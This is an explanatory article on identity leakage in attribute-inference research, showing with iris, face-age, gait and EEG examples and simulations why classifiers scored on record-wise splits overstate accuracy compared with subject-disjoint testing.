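# Identity leakage in attribute inference: why classifiers must be tested on people they have not seen

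## Predicting a personal attribute and testing the prediction

Attribute inference means predicting a property of a person, such as sex, age, a diagnosis or an emotion, from data such as a photograph, a voice recording or a recording of brain activity. Researchers usually build the predictor with machine learning. A program adjusts itself to match the correct answers on a set of training examples, and the researchers then measure how often it is right on examples they kept back. These datasets often contain several examples from each person. If the same person's examples are used in both training and testing, a program that can tell individuals apart may recognise that person and repeat the answer from training, without having found anything that distinguishes men from women or the ill from the healthy. *Identity leakage*, or identity confounding, occurs when information about a test person's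 identity, learned in training, raises the measured accuracy on the attribute.

Predicting a person's sex from a picture of one eye is a simple case of attribute inference. Iris-recognition systems photograph the eye in near-infrared light, which makes the texture of dark irises visible, and the pictures include the eyelids and some of the surrounding skin. Bobeldyk and Ross (2018), in *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images*, tested how well a computer can predict sex from such pictures. Their largest dataset held 41,830 usable images of 1,096 people, about 38 each, from three cameras and both eyes. The biometric literature uses "gender" and "sex" interchangeably, and the labels in this dataset are simply male or female. Much of the interest in predicting sex from eye images comes from forensics. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun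 (2026), in *Periocular Soft Biometrics*, a survey of predictions from the eye region, list uses that include filtering surveillance footage, checking age, and detecting synthetic video in which a face's apparent age or sex is inconsistent.

### Features, labels and held-out data

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, in this case "male" and "female". The *label* is the correct class, recorded in advance for each image. The *features* are the numbers the classifier works on. Bobeldyk and Ross computed a texture code for every pixel of an image, cut the image into tiles of 20 by 20 pixels, and counted how often each code occurred in each tile. These counts, joined into one list, were the features. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that computes a boundary between two classes of points.

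Neural networks derive their own features from the raw pixels or signal. An *embedding* is the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent an input. Face-recognition systems store one embedding, called a template, for each enrolled person and compare new photographs with it. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that these embeddings also encode sex, age and ethnicity, although nobody trained the network to predict them. The same numbers can therefore be used to tell people apart and to predict attributes they share, which is one reason the two are hard to separate in a test.

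To test whether a classifier works, researchers divide the data into a *training set*, from which the classifier learns, and a *test set*, on which they score it. Scoring it on its training examples is a mistake, because a model that just repeated stored labels would get a perfect score and still fail on new data. *Cross-validation*, the testing guide for the widely used software library scikit-learn, opens with this warning. Researchers who try many settings often hold out a third portion, the *validation set*, to avoid accidentally tuning the classifier to the test set.

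A single division of the data can produce a score that is too high or too low by chance. In *k-fold cross-validation*, researchers divide the data into k parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been used for testing. They then average the k scores. Bobeldyk and Ross used a similar procedure. They randomly divided the people five times, with 60% for training and 40% for testing, and averaged the five results.

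### What a score means

*Accuracy* is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Bobeldyk and Ross reached about 86% from a single image. How good that is depends on the score possible without looking at the eye. Their dataset contained 629 women and 467 men, so a program that always answered "female" would be correct for about 57% of the people. This score is the *majority-class baseline*. The *chance level* is the score of random guessing, which is 50% for two classes of equal size. Bobeldyk and Ross left out 162 randomly selected women to make the classes equal, which lowered the baseline to 50% as well. Researchers can also estimate chance by experiment. They shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier, and measure its accuracy when the labels have no real relation to the images.

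*Balanced accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on each class, averaged over the classes. Bobeldyk and Ross's classifier was right on 83.2% of women's left-eye images and 88.6% of men's, so its balanced accuracy was 85.9%. A program that always answered "female" would be right on all the women and none of the men, so it would score 50% whatever the proportion of women in the dataset. The measure matters most for diagnoses. If one person in twenty is ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time but detects no one who is ill. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) list the use of plain accuracy on heavily unequal classes among the recurring faults of published work.

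Many classifiers output a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, and researchers often report their *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient, than to a randomly chosen negative case, such as a healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative case.

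All these measures correct for the mix of classes or the choice of threshold, but not for the choice of people. If the test set contains people from the training set, accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC can all rise, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

### Subjects, records and two ways to split

A *subject* is one person in a dataset, whom speech researchers call a *speaker*. A *record* is one item of data from a subject, such as a photograph, an utterance or a few seconds of signal. An attribute is *fixed* if it has the same value in all of a subject's records, as sex normally does, and *varying* if it changes between them, as emotion and physical activity do. Whether an attribute is fixed or varying also depends on the dataset. For example, age is fixed in photographs taken on one afternoon but varies in a collection that spans ten years.

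When each subject has several records, there are two ways to divide the data into training and test sets. A *record-wise split* assigns each record to a set regardless of whose it is. A *subject-disjoint split* puts all of a subject's records in the same set. The table shows both splits for four subjects with three records each.

| Person | Sex | Record-wise split (records 1, 2, 3) | Subject-disjoint split (records 1, 2, 3) |
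|---|---|---|---|
| A | female | train, test, train | train, train, train |
| B | male | test, train, test | train, train, train |
| C | female | train, train, test | test, test, test |
| D | male | test, test, train | test, test, test |

Both splits put six records in each set, and no record appears twice. Under the record-wise split, the classifier trains on at least one other image of every person in the test set, whereas under the subject-disjoint split it trains on no images of C or D.

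The more records each person contributes, the more likely that person is to appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 60% of the records to training. A person with three records then has a chance of about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of having all of them in the test set. For a person with 38 records, the average in the eye dataset, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. A record-wise test on such data would therefore include practically no one who was absent from training. If each person has only one record, splitting by record is the same as splitting by person.

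The *split gap* is the accuracy under a record-wise split minus the accuracy under a subject-disjoint split. It can be large. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) measured 77% accuracy on iris images when the same people appeared on both sides of the split, and 61% when the people were different.

Terminology differs between fields. Researchers in clinical machine learning usually distinguish *record-wise* from *subject-wise* splits, the terms used in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017). Iris researchers call a subject-wise split *person-disjoint* or *subject-disjoint*, and speech researchers call it *speaker-independent*. *Identity-disjoint* and *subject-exclusive* mean the same thing. Programmers use the term *group-wise* cross-validation, where each person is a group, and if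 every fold is a single person, it is called *leave-one-subject-out*. A record-wise split is also called a *random* split, or a *segment-based* split when the records are pieces of a longer signal.

The phrase "mutually exclusive training and test sets" can mean that the sets share no people, or only that they share no images. Bobeldyk and Ross point to a 2017 paper on sex and race prediction by Singh and colleagues, who described their sets as mutually exclusive and explained that no *image* occurred in both. Both halves of the table above would meet that condition.

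### Leakage and shortcuts

Identity leakage belongs to two wider families of error, and each brings out a different side of it.

*Data leakage* is an evaluation fault that Kapoor and Narayanan define as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It usually inflates the score, because the relationship is absent from the population that the scientific claim is about. In one of their examples, a study predicted high blood pressure from patient data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Identity leakage falls under one of the eight types in their taxonomy, dependence between training and test samples. The extreme case, which they call "unfortunately common", is when both sets contain samples from the same people. They cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue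 images, but was tested on other images of patients in the training set.

They add that such dependence is leakage only if the claim is about a population without it. For example, a phone that needs to recognise only its owner's movements may fairly be tested on its owner. They also list duplicate records as a separate type of leakage, which is useful because deleting duplicates does not prevent identity leakage, since two different photographs of the same eye are not duplicates.

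In privacy research, "attribute leakage" means that a stored face template meant for identification reveals its owner's sex or ethnicity. Identity leakage is a different problem, in which information about identity affects a test of attribute prediction. Identity leakage can also affect measurements of attribute leakage, so Öztürk and colleagues measure how well an attacker can predict the attribute of people outside the attacker's own labelled collection. When each person is assigned one label, identity determines the label, and an attacker who already held a labelled template of the same person could find the label by matching the two templates.

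*Shortcut learning* is a fault in the rule a classifier has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A network that seems to recognise cows may be responding to grass, and fail when the cow stands on a beach. Mascara can provide a similar shortcut for predicting gender from iris images, because it darkens the lashes of many of the women and none of the men in the dataset of Kuehlkamp and colleagues.

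Geirhos and colleagues also describe a case much like identity leakage. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Identifying the hospital supports only a good guess, because some of its patients have pneumonia and others don't. The shortcut is stronger when a classifier can recognise people and the attribute is fixed, because every sample from a person then has the same label.

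An ordinary test cannot expose a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy example. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes. A record-wise split has the same flaw as the first test. The test records are new, but they come from people in the training set, so each person is still linked to the same label. The classifier can therefore repeat the labels of people it has already seen, just as a classifier scored on its own training data can repeat the labels of images.

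Anyone with the list of subjects can check whether the same people appear in the training and test sets, but this does not show whether the classifier has used the overlap. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an experiment with sound recordings in which the researchers planted five misleading correlations in the training data and found shortcut learning in four cases. A classifier is therefore likely to use an available cue, but it may not, and one tested on people it has already seen may still have learned the attribute properly.

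Published scores seldom show by themselves why a classifier did well. The survey by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues lists an accuracy of 99.67% for predicting sex from 10,950 eye-region images of 261 people, about 42 images each. The table of results has no column for how the images were split between training and testing, and Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues caution that the studies in it may follow different protocols. The accuracy could be high because the eye region shows a person's sex almost without fail, because the classifier recognised the 261 people, or partly for both reasons. The question for any high score in attribute inference is therefore how much of it comes from learning the attribute and how much from recognising the people.

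## How recognising a person produces the right attribute: argument and simulation

### Identity settles a fixed attribute

Recognising a person is enough to get a fixed attribute right, and Öztürk and colleagues give a formal argument for why. They write C for the attribute, Y for the person's identity and R for the stored numbers that represent a face. Annotators of face datasets usually label each person once and copy the label to all of that person's photographs. Every identity therefore has exactly one value of the attribute, which makes C a function of Y. If R is good enough to identify the person, Y is a function of R, and so C is also a function of R.

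*Entropy* turns this into a quantity. The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the features. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the attribute's values, where p is the share of each value. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit if half the people are women and zero if all of them are. The conditional entropy H(C | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the features are available. Features that identify the person leave none:

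H(C | R) = 0

If features R identify every person, they leave no uncertainty about a fixed attribute C, so H(C | R) = 0. If they are unrelated to the attribute, they leave all of the uncertainty, so H(C | R) = H(C), which is above zero whenever both values of the attribute occur. No set of features can satisfy both equations. Öztürk and colleagues, who want to hide sex and ethnicity in stored face templates, conclude that removing a fixed attribute completely must make people harder to tell apart.

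A classifier can infer the right attribute without identifying the person exactly. Since the person determines the attribute, the features R leave at most as much uncertainty about the attribute C as about the person Y (H(C | R) ≤ H(Y | R)). They often leave much less. For example, a blurred photograph might fit three people in the training set equally well, but if all three are women, the label is certain.

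A classifier that recognises a person can get the label from a lookup table with one entry per person, so it doesn't need a rule that holds for new people. VGGFace2, the face collection on which Öztürk and colleagues trained their classifiers, has 3,142,284 photographs with a sex label but only 8,631 people. A table of 8,631 entries would label every photograph but have no entry for anyone outside the collection.

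The features need not be related to the attribute either. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is an exchange between Saeb and colleagues and two reviewers of their paper. In it, Saeb and colleagues point out that a record-wise test on a small group could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length. Nose length helps identify each member of a small group, and the classifier has already seen that person's diagnosis in the training data.

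A classifier can recognise people without being trained to name them or having a separate step for it. Records from one person tend to have similar features, so a flexible classifier can fit the training labels by drawing a boundary around each person's cluster of records instead of one boundary between the sexes. Either solution can get a perfect score on a record-wise test.

### How much recognition adds to the score

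A simple model puts numbers on the argument. Suppose that a test record comes from someone in the training set, and that the classifier recognises this person with probability q. It then repeats the stored label, which is right because the attribute is fixed. In the remaining cases it falls back on whatever it has learned about the attribute itself, and is right with probability a. Its record-wise accuracy is

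q + (1 − q)a

Under a subject-disjoint split, the classifier has nobody to recognise, so its accuracy is a. With q = 0.8 and a = 0.55, the record-wise accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.91. The same classifier therefore scores 91% on people from its training set and 55% on new people, where chance is 50%.

The split gap in this model is q(1 − a), here 36 percentage points, so it depends on how predictable the attribute is as well as on how often the classifier recognises people. If q stays at 0.8, accuracies of 50%, 75% and 95% on new people become 90%, 95% and 99% under a record-wise split. An attribute that the classifier cannot predict at all in new people then looks almost as predictable as one that it predicts very well. A small gap is also weak evidence that recognition is rare. In the 95% case, the gap is only four points even though the classifier recognises the person in four records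 out of five.

Given both accuracies, q is the gap between them divided by 1 − a. Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured accuracies of 77% and 61% on iris images, which gives a q of 0.16 / 0.39, or about 0.41. If only some of the test records come from people in the training set, the gap shrinks in proportion to their share.

Such estimates are rough, because the model makes several assumptions:

- The classifier never mistakes one person for another. A real one sometimes will, and will then repeat the wrong person's label. With two equally common classes that label is still right about half the time, and more often if people who look alike tend to share the attribute.
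- The accuracy a is the same for new people as for familiar people whom the classifier fails to recognise. A record that is hard to recognise may just be a poor recording, in which the attribute is hard to detect too.
- The classifier learns equally well under both splits. In practice a record-wise training set usually contains some records from everyone, while a subject-disjoint one leaves some people out and so offers less variety.

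A subject-disjoint split prevents memorised labels from raising the test score, but a classifier can still memorise people, because the training set holds many records of each. A classifier that uses its capacity to tell individuals apart may learn less about the attribute, which would lower *a*.

In the model, the choice of split also does not matter when q is zero. Saeb and colleagues accept in the exchange that there is no bias if the classifier cannot learn or represent the differences between subjects, but say they have yet to see such a case in years of work with biomedical data. Gaël Varoquaux, one of the reviewers, describes the two scores as different averages. Accuracy on new patients is averaged over the people the classifier might encounter, whereas accuracy in predicting the later course of a known patient's illness is conditional on who the patient is.

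### Four walkers

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of four people, in which an algorithm diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test record the label of the most similar training record. When a single record is held out, the same person's nine other records show exactly the same speed, so the classifier is right every time and scores 100%. Holding out each person in turn produces a very different result:

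| Person held out | Speed (m/s) | Nearest speed among the others | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.6 (patient) | patient: wrong |
| Patient | 0.6 | 0.4 (healthy) | healthy: wrong |
| Healthy | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.2 (both patients) | patient: wrong |
| Patient | 0.2 | 0.4 (healthy) | healthy: wrong |

The nearest-neighbour rule scores 0%, yet Saeb and colleagues put the subject-disjoint accuracy at roughly 50%. They do not specify a classifier, but reason that the slow healthy person and the fast patient would be misjudged, which leaves two of the four correct. A rule that classifies anyone walking slower than about 0.5 metres per second as ill gives this result.

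If the boundary instead lies halfway between the two groups' average speeds in the training data, it moves each time someone is left out. This rule classifies the slowest patient correctly and both people in the middle incorrectly. It cannot classify the fastest walker, because the remaining healthy person's speed and the two patients' average speed are both 0.4. Its accuracy is therefore 25% or 50%, depending on how it breaks the tie.

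These subject-disjoint scores are free of identity leakage, but they range from 0% to 50% because each person counts for 25 percentage points. A program that ignored walking speed and always gave the more common training label would also score 0%, because leaving out a healthy person leaves two patients and one healthy person to train on, and leaving out a patient does the opposite. The 0% is therefore not evidence that walking speed is misleading. A program that tossed a coin once for each person would have a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. The subject-disjoint split removes the false 100%, but four people are too few to provide a useful estimate.

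More records from the same four people would not help. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) illustrate this in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, with 600 short segments of EEG (the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp) from 30 people. For a claim about new people, these count as 30 independent units. They also warn that repeating a record-wise split many times can give very similar scores. This consistency shows that the score does not depend on one lucky split, but the score still measures performance on people from the training set.

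### Simulated patients

In real data, nobody knows exactly how much of the difference between two people comes from a disease and how much is just individual. Saeb and colleagues therefore generated artificial patients, for whom they could set both amounts. They computed each feature of each record as

feature value = aβ + bu + cv + dε

Here a is the size of the disease effect, not the accuracy a above, and u, v and ε are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

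| Term | What it represents | Where it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| aβ | the effect of the disease, with β = 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people | in all features and records of one person |
| bu | how this person differs from others on this feature | in all records of one person |
| cv | fluctuation within the person | nowhere: it is new in every record |
| dε | the general level of the feature | in everyone |

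The term bu acts as a fingerprint. It carries no information about the disease, but it recurs in every record from the same person.

Each simulated study had 4 to 32 subjects, half of them patients, with 100 records per subject and ten features per record. Saeb and colleagues fixed a at 0.5, so that patients and healthy people differed by 1 on average on every feature, and d at 0.1. They varied b and c from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For each setting they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the data and tested it on the other half. They did this once with a record-wise split and once with a subject-disjoint split. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the errors. They also tested every trained classifier on ten further subjects generated from the same equation, which gave the true error for new people.

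When both kinds of variation were small, the disease dominated the features and error was low under both splits. Increasing the variation within each person (c) raised the error, especially under the subject-disjoint split. In studies with few subjects, increasing only the variation between people (b) sharply raised the subject-disjoint error but left the record-wise error unchanged, because under the record-wise split the classifier had already trained on records from nearly every person.

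The two scores can differ widely in an extreme case. If b = 2 and c = 0 in the equation, all 100 records of a person are identical. Almost every test record in a record-wise split then has an exact copy in the training set, and a classifier that repeats the copy's label scores 100%. For new people, even the best possible classifier for this equation would be right only about 79% of the time, because individual differences often outweigh the effect of the disease.

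The comparison with new subjects showed that the subject-disjoint estimate was close to the true error and tracked it as the number of subjects changed. The record-wise estimate was far too low.

The gap between the splits was largest in the smallest studies and narrowed as Saeb and colleagues added subjects, though it did not disappear. They explain that one person is harder for a classifier to identify among many, which lowers q in the model above. A larger training group should also raise the accuracy on new people, because individual peculiarities average out and the disease effect becomes clearer. Both changes reduce q(1 − a).

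Saeb and colleagues always included a real disease effect in their simulation. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, 2017) adapted it and in several examples removed the effect, so that no classifier could do better than chance on new people. They simulated 13 patients and 7 healthy people with 10 to 20 records each, and again used a random forest. When people differed only in their personal averages, the record-wise AUC was 0.89, although the correct value was 0.5.

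Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found leakage when they simulated people who all had the same average but whose successive records resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. The AUC was 0.80 with a record-wise split and 0.57 with a subject-disjoint split. A record-wise split scatters each person's records randomly over both sets, so most test records have a close neighbour in time among the training records. There was no disease to detect, so the subject-disjoint AUC must have differed from 0.5 by chance, in a very small sample. Differences in how widely people's values spread also caused leakage, though less.

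When Chaibub Neto and colleagues added a strong disease effect to the example with correlated records, the AUC rose to 0.97 with record-wise splits and 0.95 with subject-disjoint splits. The records could still be used to identify people, but the disease was so easy to detect that recognising the person added little. Only one of their six examples had no identity leakage. In that example, every record of every person came from the same distribution, so neither people nor diagnoses differed. A disease effect by itself makes people slightly distinguishable, and the researchers could not think of a way to include one in their model without some leakage.

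### Attributes that change within a person

Looking up a person's attribute from their identity works only when the attribute is fixed. If every actor in a speech dataset speaks ten sentences angrily and ten calmly, someone who recognises the actor but ignores how the sentence sounds will guess the emotion correctly only half the time. Identity (Y) by itself carries no information about the label (C), so H(C | Y) = H(C).

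Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, describe the same contrast by dividing the variation in a network's embeddings into a part associated with the subject and a part associated with the label. For a fixed attribute, the subject part contains the label part, because any difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is also a difference between individuals. When each subject contributes recordings under both labels, the two parts are separate.

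Identity can still help a classifier interpret features when the attribute varies within a person. Suppose Anna's voice has a pitch of 200 hertz when she is calm and 230 when she is angry, while Ben's is 120 when he is calm and 100 when he is angry. A classifier trained on records from both can learn four separate patterns: calm Anna, angry Anna, calm Ben and angry Ben. It will then label their remaining records correctly, but it has learned no rule about anger that applies to a third speaker. A pitch of 200 hertz is a poor guide to anger among people in general, but it shows that Anna is calm. In symbols, H(C | R, Y) is smaller than H(C | R), even though Y alone is useless.

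Lin and colleagues measure how far people share such patterns. For each subject, they compute the difference between the average embeddings in the two states, then average how similar these differences are in direction across pairs of subjects. The result is near 1 if everyone changes in the same way and near 0 if each person changes in their own way. In the second case, training on other people is of little use, while training on some of the same person's records may work well. Personal records can help even if the change is the same for everyone. If anger raised every voice by 30 hertz, a classifier that used only pitch would still need each speaker's calm pitch, which a record-wise split makes available.

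The formula needs one change to cover varying attributes. Recognising the person no longer guarantees the right label, so let p be the accuracy that the classifier reaches by applying what it has learned about that particular person. Record-wise accuracy becomes

qp + (1 − q)a

and the gap becomes q(p − a). With q = 0.8 and a = 0.55 as before, and p = 0.75, the record-wise accuracy is 71% and the gap is 16 points instead of 36. Other things being equal, leakage should therefore be smaller for varying attributes. It need not be small, and Saeb and colleagues found a large gap on recordings of physical activity as well.

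If the labels are unbalanced within people, a classifier can still work partly as a lookup table from person to label. If an actor is angry in 18 of 20 recordings, a classifier that only recognises the actor can guess "angry" and be right 90% of the time. One of the datasets that Lin and colleagues analysed contains 70 EEG recordings from 17 people, who reported their stress separately for each recording. Even so, 14 of the 17 fell into the same class every time. For these 14 people, identity fully determines the stress label, just as it determines sex. Researchers can detect this before training by counting each person's labels.

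The same reasoning applies to any group of records that share a label, even if the group is only part of one person's data. *CoupleFlow* (2026) deals with auditory attention decoding, in which a program infers from EEG which of two competing voices a listener is attending to. Each listener attends to one side throughout a trial, but the side varies between trials. The EEG also has slow features specific to each trial, from sources such as electrode contact, posture and gaze. A program that recognises the trial can therefore repeat its label. Testing on segments from trials that also appeared in training raised accuracy by between 16.7 and 31.5 points. When whole trials were held out and the training and test sets shared only the stories the listeners had heard, accuracy rose by at most 2 points. A split that holds out whole people also holds out their trials, but a split within each person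 has to place each trial entirely in either the training set or the test set.

### From simulated to real people

The entropy argument proves that recognising a person is enough to produce the right label, but not that a particular classifier works this way. The simulations show what happens at chosen settings. Saeb and colleagues did not base their range for b and c on patient measurements, so the average gap over that range is not an estimate of the typical error in published work. Max Little, the other reviewer in the exchange, called this simulation "just a toy model", and Chaibub Neto and colleagues do not claim that theirs closely reproduces real mobile phone data.

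The close agreement between subject-disjoint and true error is also partly due to the simulation's design, because the ten new subjects came from the same equation as the training subjects. Real patients may come from another clinic, use a different microphone, or be older than the healthy volunteers with whom the researchers compare them. The simulation includes no such differences, so it cannot show how well a subject-disjoint score predicts performance when they are present.

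The number of subjects at which leakage fades in the simulations will not carry over to face embeddings either. Saeb and colleagues saw the gap narrow as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, with ten noisy features per record. Öztürk and colleagues started from face embeddings of 512 numbers each, produced by a network trained to tell people apart. On a benchmark of 3,531 people, these embeddings matched 97.6% of pairs from the same person at a threshold that wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs from different people. With features this distinctive, a classifier could still recognise individuals in datasets far larger than any in the simulations.

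## Comparing the two splits on eyes and faces

The cleanest way to measure a split gap on real data is to run one method on one dataset under both splits. Researchers who estimate age from faces have done this several times. The best-known iris comparison comes close, but it used a different dataset for each split.

### Sex from irises

Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested how well a classifier can predict sex from the iris alone. Software located the iris in each near-infrared image, converted it to a standard rectangle and masked any parts covered by eyelids or lashes. A simple neural network then received the brightness of each pixel. The researchers trained it on 80% of the images, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with new random splits. Accuracy over the ten splits averaged 77% when some of the same people appeared in both the training and test images, and 61% when none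 did.

A single split with overlapping people could produce a score of 100%, and most earlier papers had relied on one split. Kuehlkamp and colleagues report an average of 77% plus or minus 2.6 points. That margin is hard to reconcile with single scores of 100%, unless it measures something other than the spread across splits.

The 16-point difference can't be attributed to the split alone, because the two figures come from different datasets. The 61% comes from the Gender-from-Iris dataset, which has one image of each iris. The 77% comes from an earlier version with fewer irises and several images of some of them. With fewer people to learn from, a classifier would probably do worse on new people, so a subject-disjoint split of the earlier version might have shown a larger gap. If more of the women in that version wore make-up, the gap might instead have been smaller. Only testing the earlier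 version with that split could settle this. The previous section's estimate that the classifier recognised people in about 41% of cases is uncertain for the same reason.

It is also unclear whether the 61% comes entirely from new people. Kuehlkamp and colleagues describe every trial on the Gender-from-Iris dataset as person-disjoint, on the grounds that it has one image per iris. But the dataset includes both eyes of each of its 1,500 people, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets unless the researchers analyse left and right eyes separately or keep each pair together. They trained their convolutional networks, a type of neural network designed for images, separately for each eye, but they do not say what they did for the simpler networks behind the 61%. If they pooled the eyes and split up some pairs, the accuracy on new people could be below 61%.

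Earlier results show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. In the review by Kuehlkamp and colleagues, the highest accuracy, 96.67%, comes from a 2014 study whose training and test sets shared people, while a 2011 study that tested on different people reported between 47.67% and 62.17%. In 2016, Tapia, Perez and Bowyer obtained 91% on a dataset with people in both sets and 85.33% on the Gender-from-Iris dataset. That difference is less than six points, and it also comes from comparing two datasets.

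The 85.33% is also much higher than anything Kuehlkamp and colleagues achieved with the iris region of the same images. Their best average was 66%, reached by counting local texture patterns instead of using raw brightness. Tapia and colleagues used a single split, but luck is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap, because chance typically moves a score by two or three points with about 600 test images. The choice of features and classifier must therefore matter too, and accuracy on new people remains uncertain even when the split is sound.

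### Mascara as a second shortcut

A subject-disjoint split prevents a classifier from benefiting from recognising people, but it can still benefit from cues that different people share. Kuehlkamp and colleagues inspected the Gender-from-Iris images and found mascara or eyeliner in just over 60% of the women's images and in none of the men's. Mascara can affect an iris classifier even when the software tries to exclude the lashes. Any darkened lash the software misses remains in the iris image, while each one it detects enlarges the masked area, whose size and shape can reveal the make-up.

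Make-up could raise accuracy through brightness alone. Images of women with make-up were darker on average than images of men, and a single threshold on average brightness distinguished the two with better than 60% accuracy. For women without make-up, a similar threshold was right only about half the time, no better than chance. The neural network that received every pixel was hardly more accurate than the brightness threshold, so it may have learned little more than average brightness.

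The researchers then trained networks on men and only those women who wore make-up. Accuracy was 64% on the iris region and 88% on images of the whole eye, where the lashes are fully visible. In another test, a network given only the shape of the masked area, with no iris texture, still predicted sex with about 60% accuracy, similar to networks that received the iris itself. Kuehlkamp and colleagues attribute this to mascara. They did not report the same test on women without make-up, so natural differences in lashes or eyelids could also have contributed.

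A program that detected make-up perfectly and used no other cue to sex would be right about all the men in this dataset and just over 60% of the women, or about 80% of the images overall. The networks that Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained on whole-eye images of everyone also averaged around 80%. This may be a coincidence, but make-up alone could produce such a score. Larger images did not improve accuracy, so the networks were probably not using fine iris texture.

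A network trained on men and women without visible make-up was only slightly less accurate overall on the iris region, so visible make-up does not explain all of the signal. The rest could come from iris texture, the lashes, or make-up too faint to notice.

A subject-disjoint split cannot expose this shortcut, because women in the test set wear mascara just as women in the training set do. A score based on mascara may fairly measure how well a program predicts sex in similar photographs, but it is not evidence that men's and women's irises differ. Kuehlkamp and colleagues therefore recommend a dataset that is both subject-disjoint and free of mascara.

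### Age from police photographs

Age is almost a fixed attribute in MORPH, the most widely used dataset for estimating age from faces. It contains 55,134 police photographs of 13,617 people, about four each. Many people appear several times at the same age or a few years apart. Someone might have been photographed twice at 31 and once at 33. If one photograph taken at 31 is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a program that matches the two faces gets the age exactly right without having learned how faces age. If the test photograph is the one taken at 33, the program is off by two years.

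Record-wise splits of MORPH usually put 80% of the photographs in the training set. If someone has four photographs and one is in the test set, at least one of the others is almost certainly in the training set. Hiba and Keller (2021), in *Hierarchical Attention-based Age Estimation and Bias Estimation*, argue that a face-recognition program with no training in age estimation could achieve perfect accuracy on such a test. Perfect accuracy is an upper limit, since it requires every test photograph to have a training photograph of the same person at the same age.

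The usual measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of years by which the estimates are wrong. Several methods have results on MORPH under both splits:

| Method | Error, record-wise (years) | Error, subject-disjoint (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance loss | 2.16 | 2.79 | 0.63 |
| Label distribution | 1.82 | 2.98 | 1.16 |
| Hard ranking | 1.73 | 3.09 | 1.36 |
| Soft ranking | 1.77 | 2.89 | 1.12 |
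| Hierarchical attention | 1.13 | 2.53 | 1.40 |

Hiba and Keller developed the hierarchical attention method, which combines several altered copies of each photograph and then refines a rough estimate of the person's age. They also quote the figures for the mean-variance loss, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2018. The other three rows come from *Soft-ranking Label Encoding for Robust Facial Age Estimation* by Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2019). Every method was less accurate on new people, and hierarchical attention's error more than doubled. These comparisons are cleaner than the one for irises because both splits use photographs from the same collection.

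The record-wise results also exaggerate progress. The error fell by 48% from the mean-variance loss to hierarchical attention under the record-wise split, from 2.16 to 1.13 years, but by only 9% on new people, from 2.79 to 2.53 years. Both methods use the same type of network, but Hiba and Keller first trained theirs to recognise the people in the training set. Under a record-wise split, most people in the test set are also in the training set, so this training probably contributed to the unusually low error.

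### When the split changes the winner

The split can also change which method appears best. Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a person's age to the same network during training:

- *Label distribution* spreads the correct answer over neighbouring ages. For a 50-year-old, 49 and 51 count as nearly right.
- *Hard ranking* turns the age into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is older than 30, older than 31, and so on.
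- *Soft ranking*, their own method, asks similar questions but accepts graded answers close to the true age.

Hard ranking had the lowest error of the three under the record-wise split and the highest under the subject-disjoint split. Zeng and colleagues explain that hard ranking pushes the network towards confident answers, which makes it more likely to fit the peculiarities of its training photographs. This usually increases error on new data, but it can reduce error when the test set contains the same people at similar ages.

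The best amount of softening changed in the same way. Label distribution and soft ranking have a setting, in years, that controls how far the correct answer spreads to neighbouring ages. Zeng and colleagues used 0.4 years in their final model for the record-wise split and 3.6 years for the subject-disjoint split. A researcher who tuned this setting on a record-wise split would therefore choose a value that suits familiar faces but works less well on new ones.

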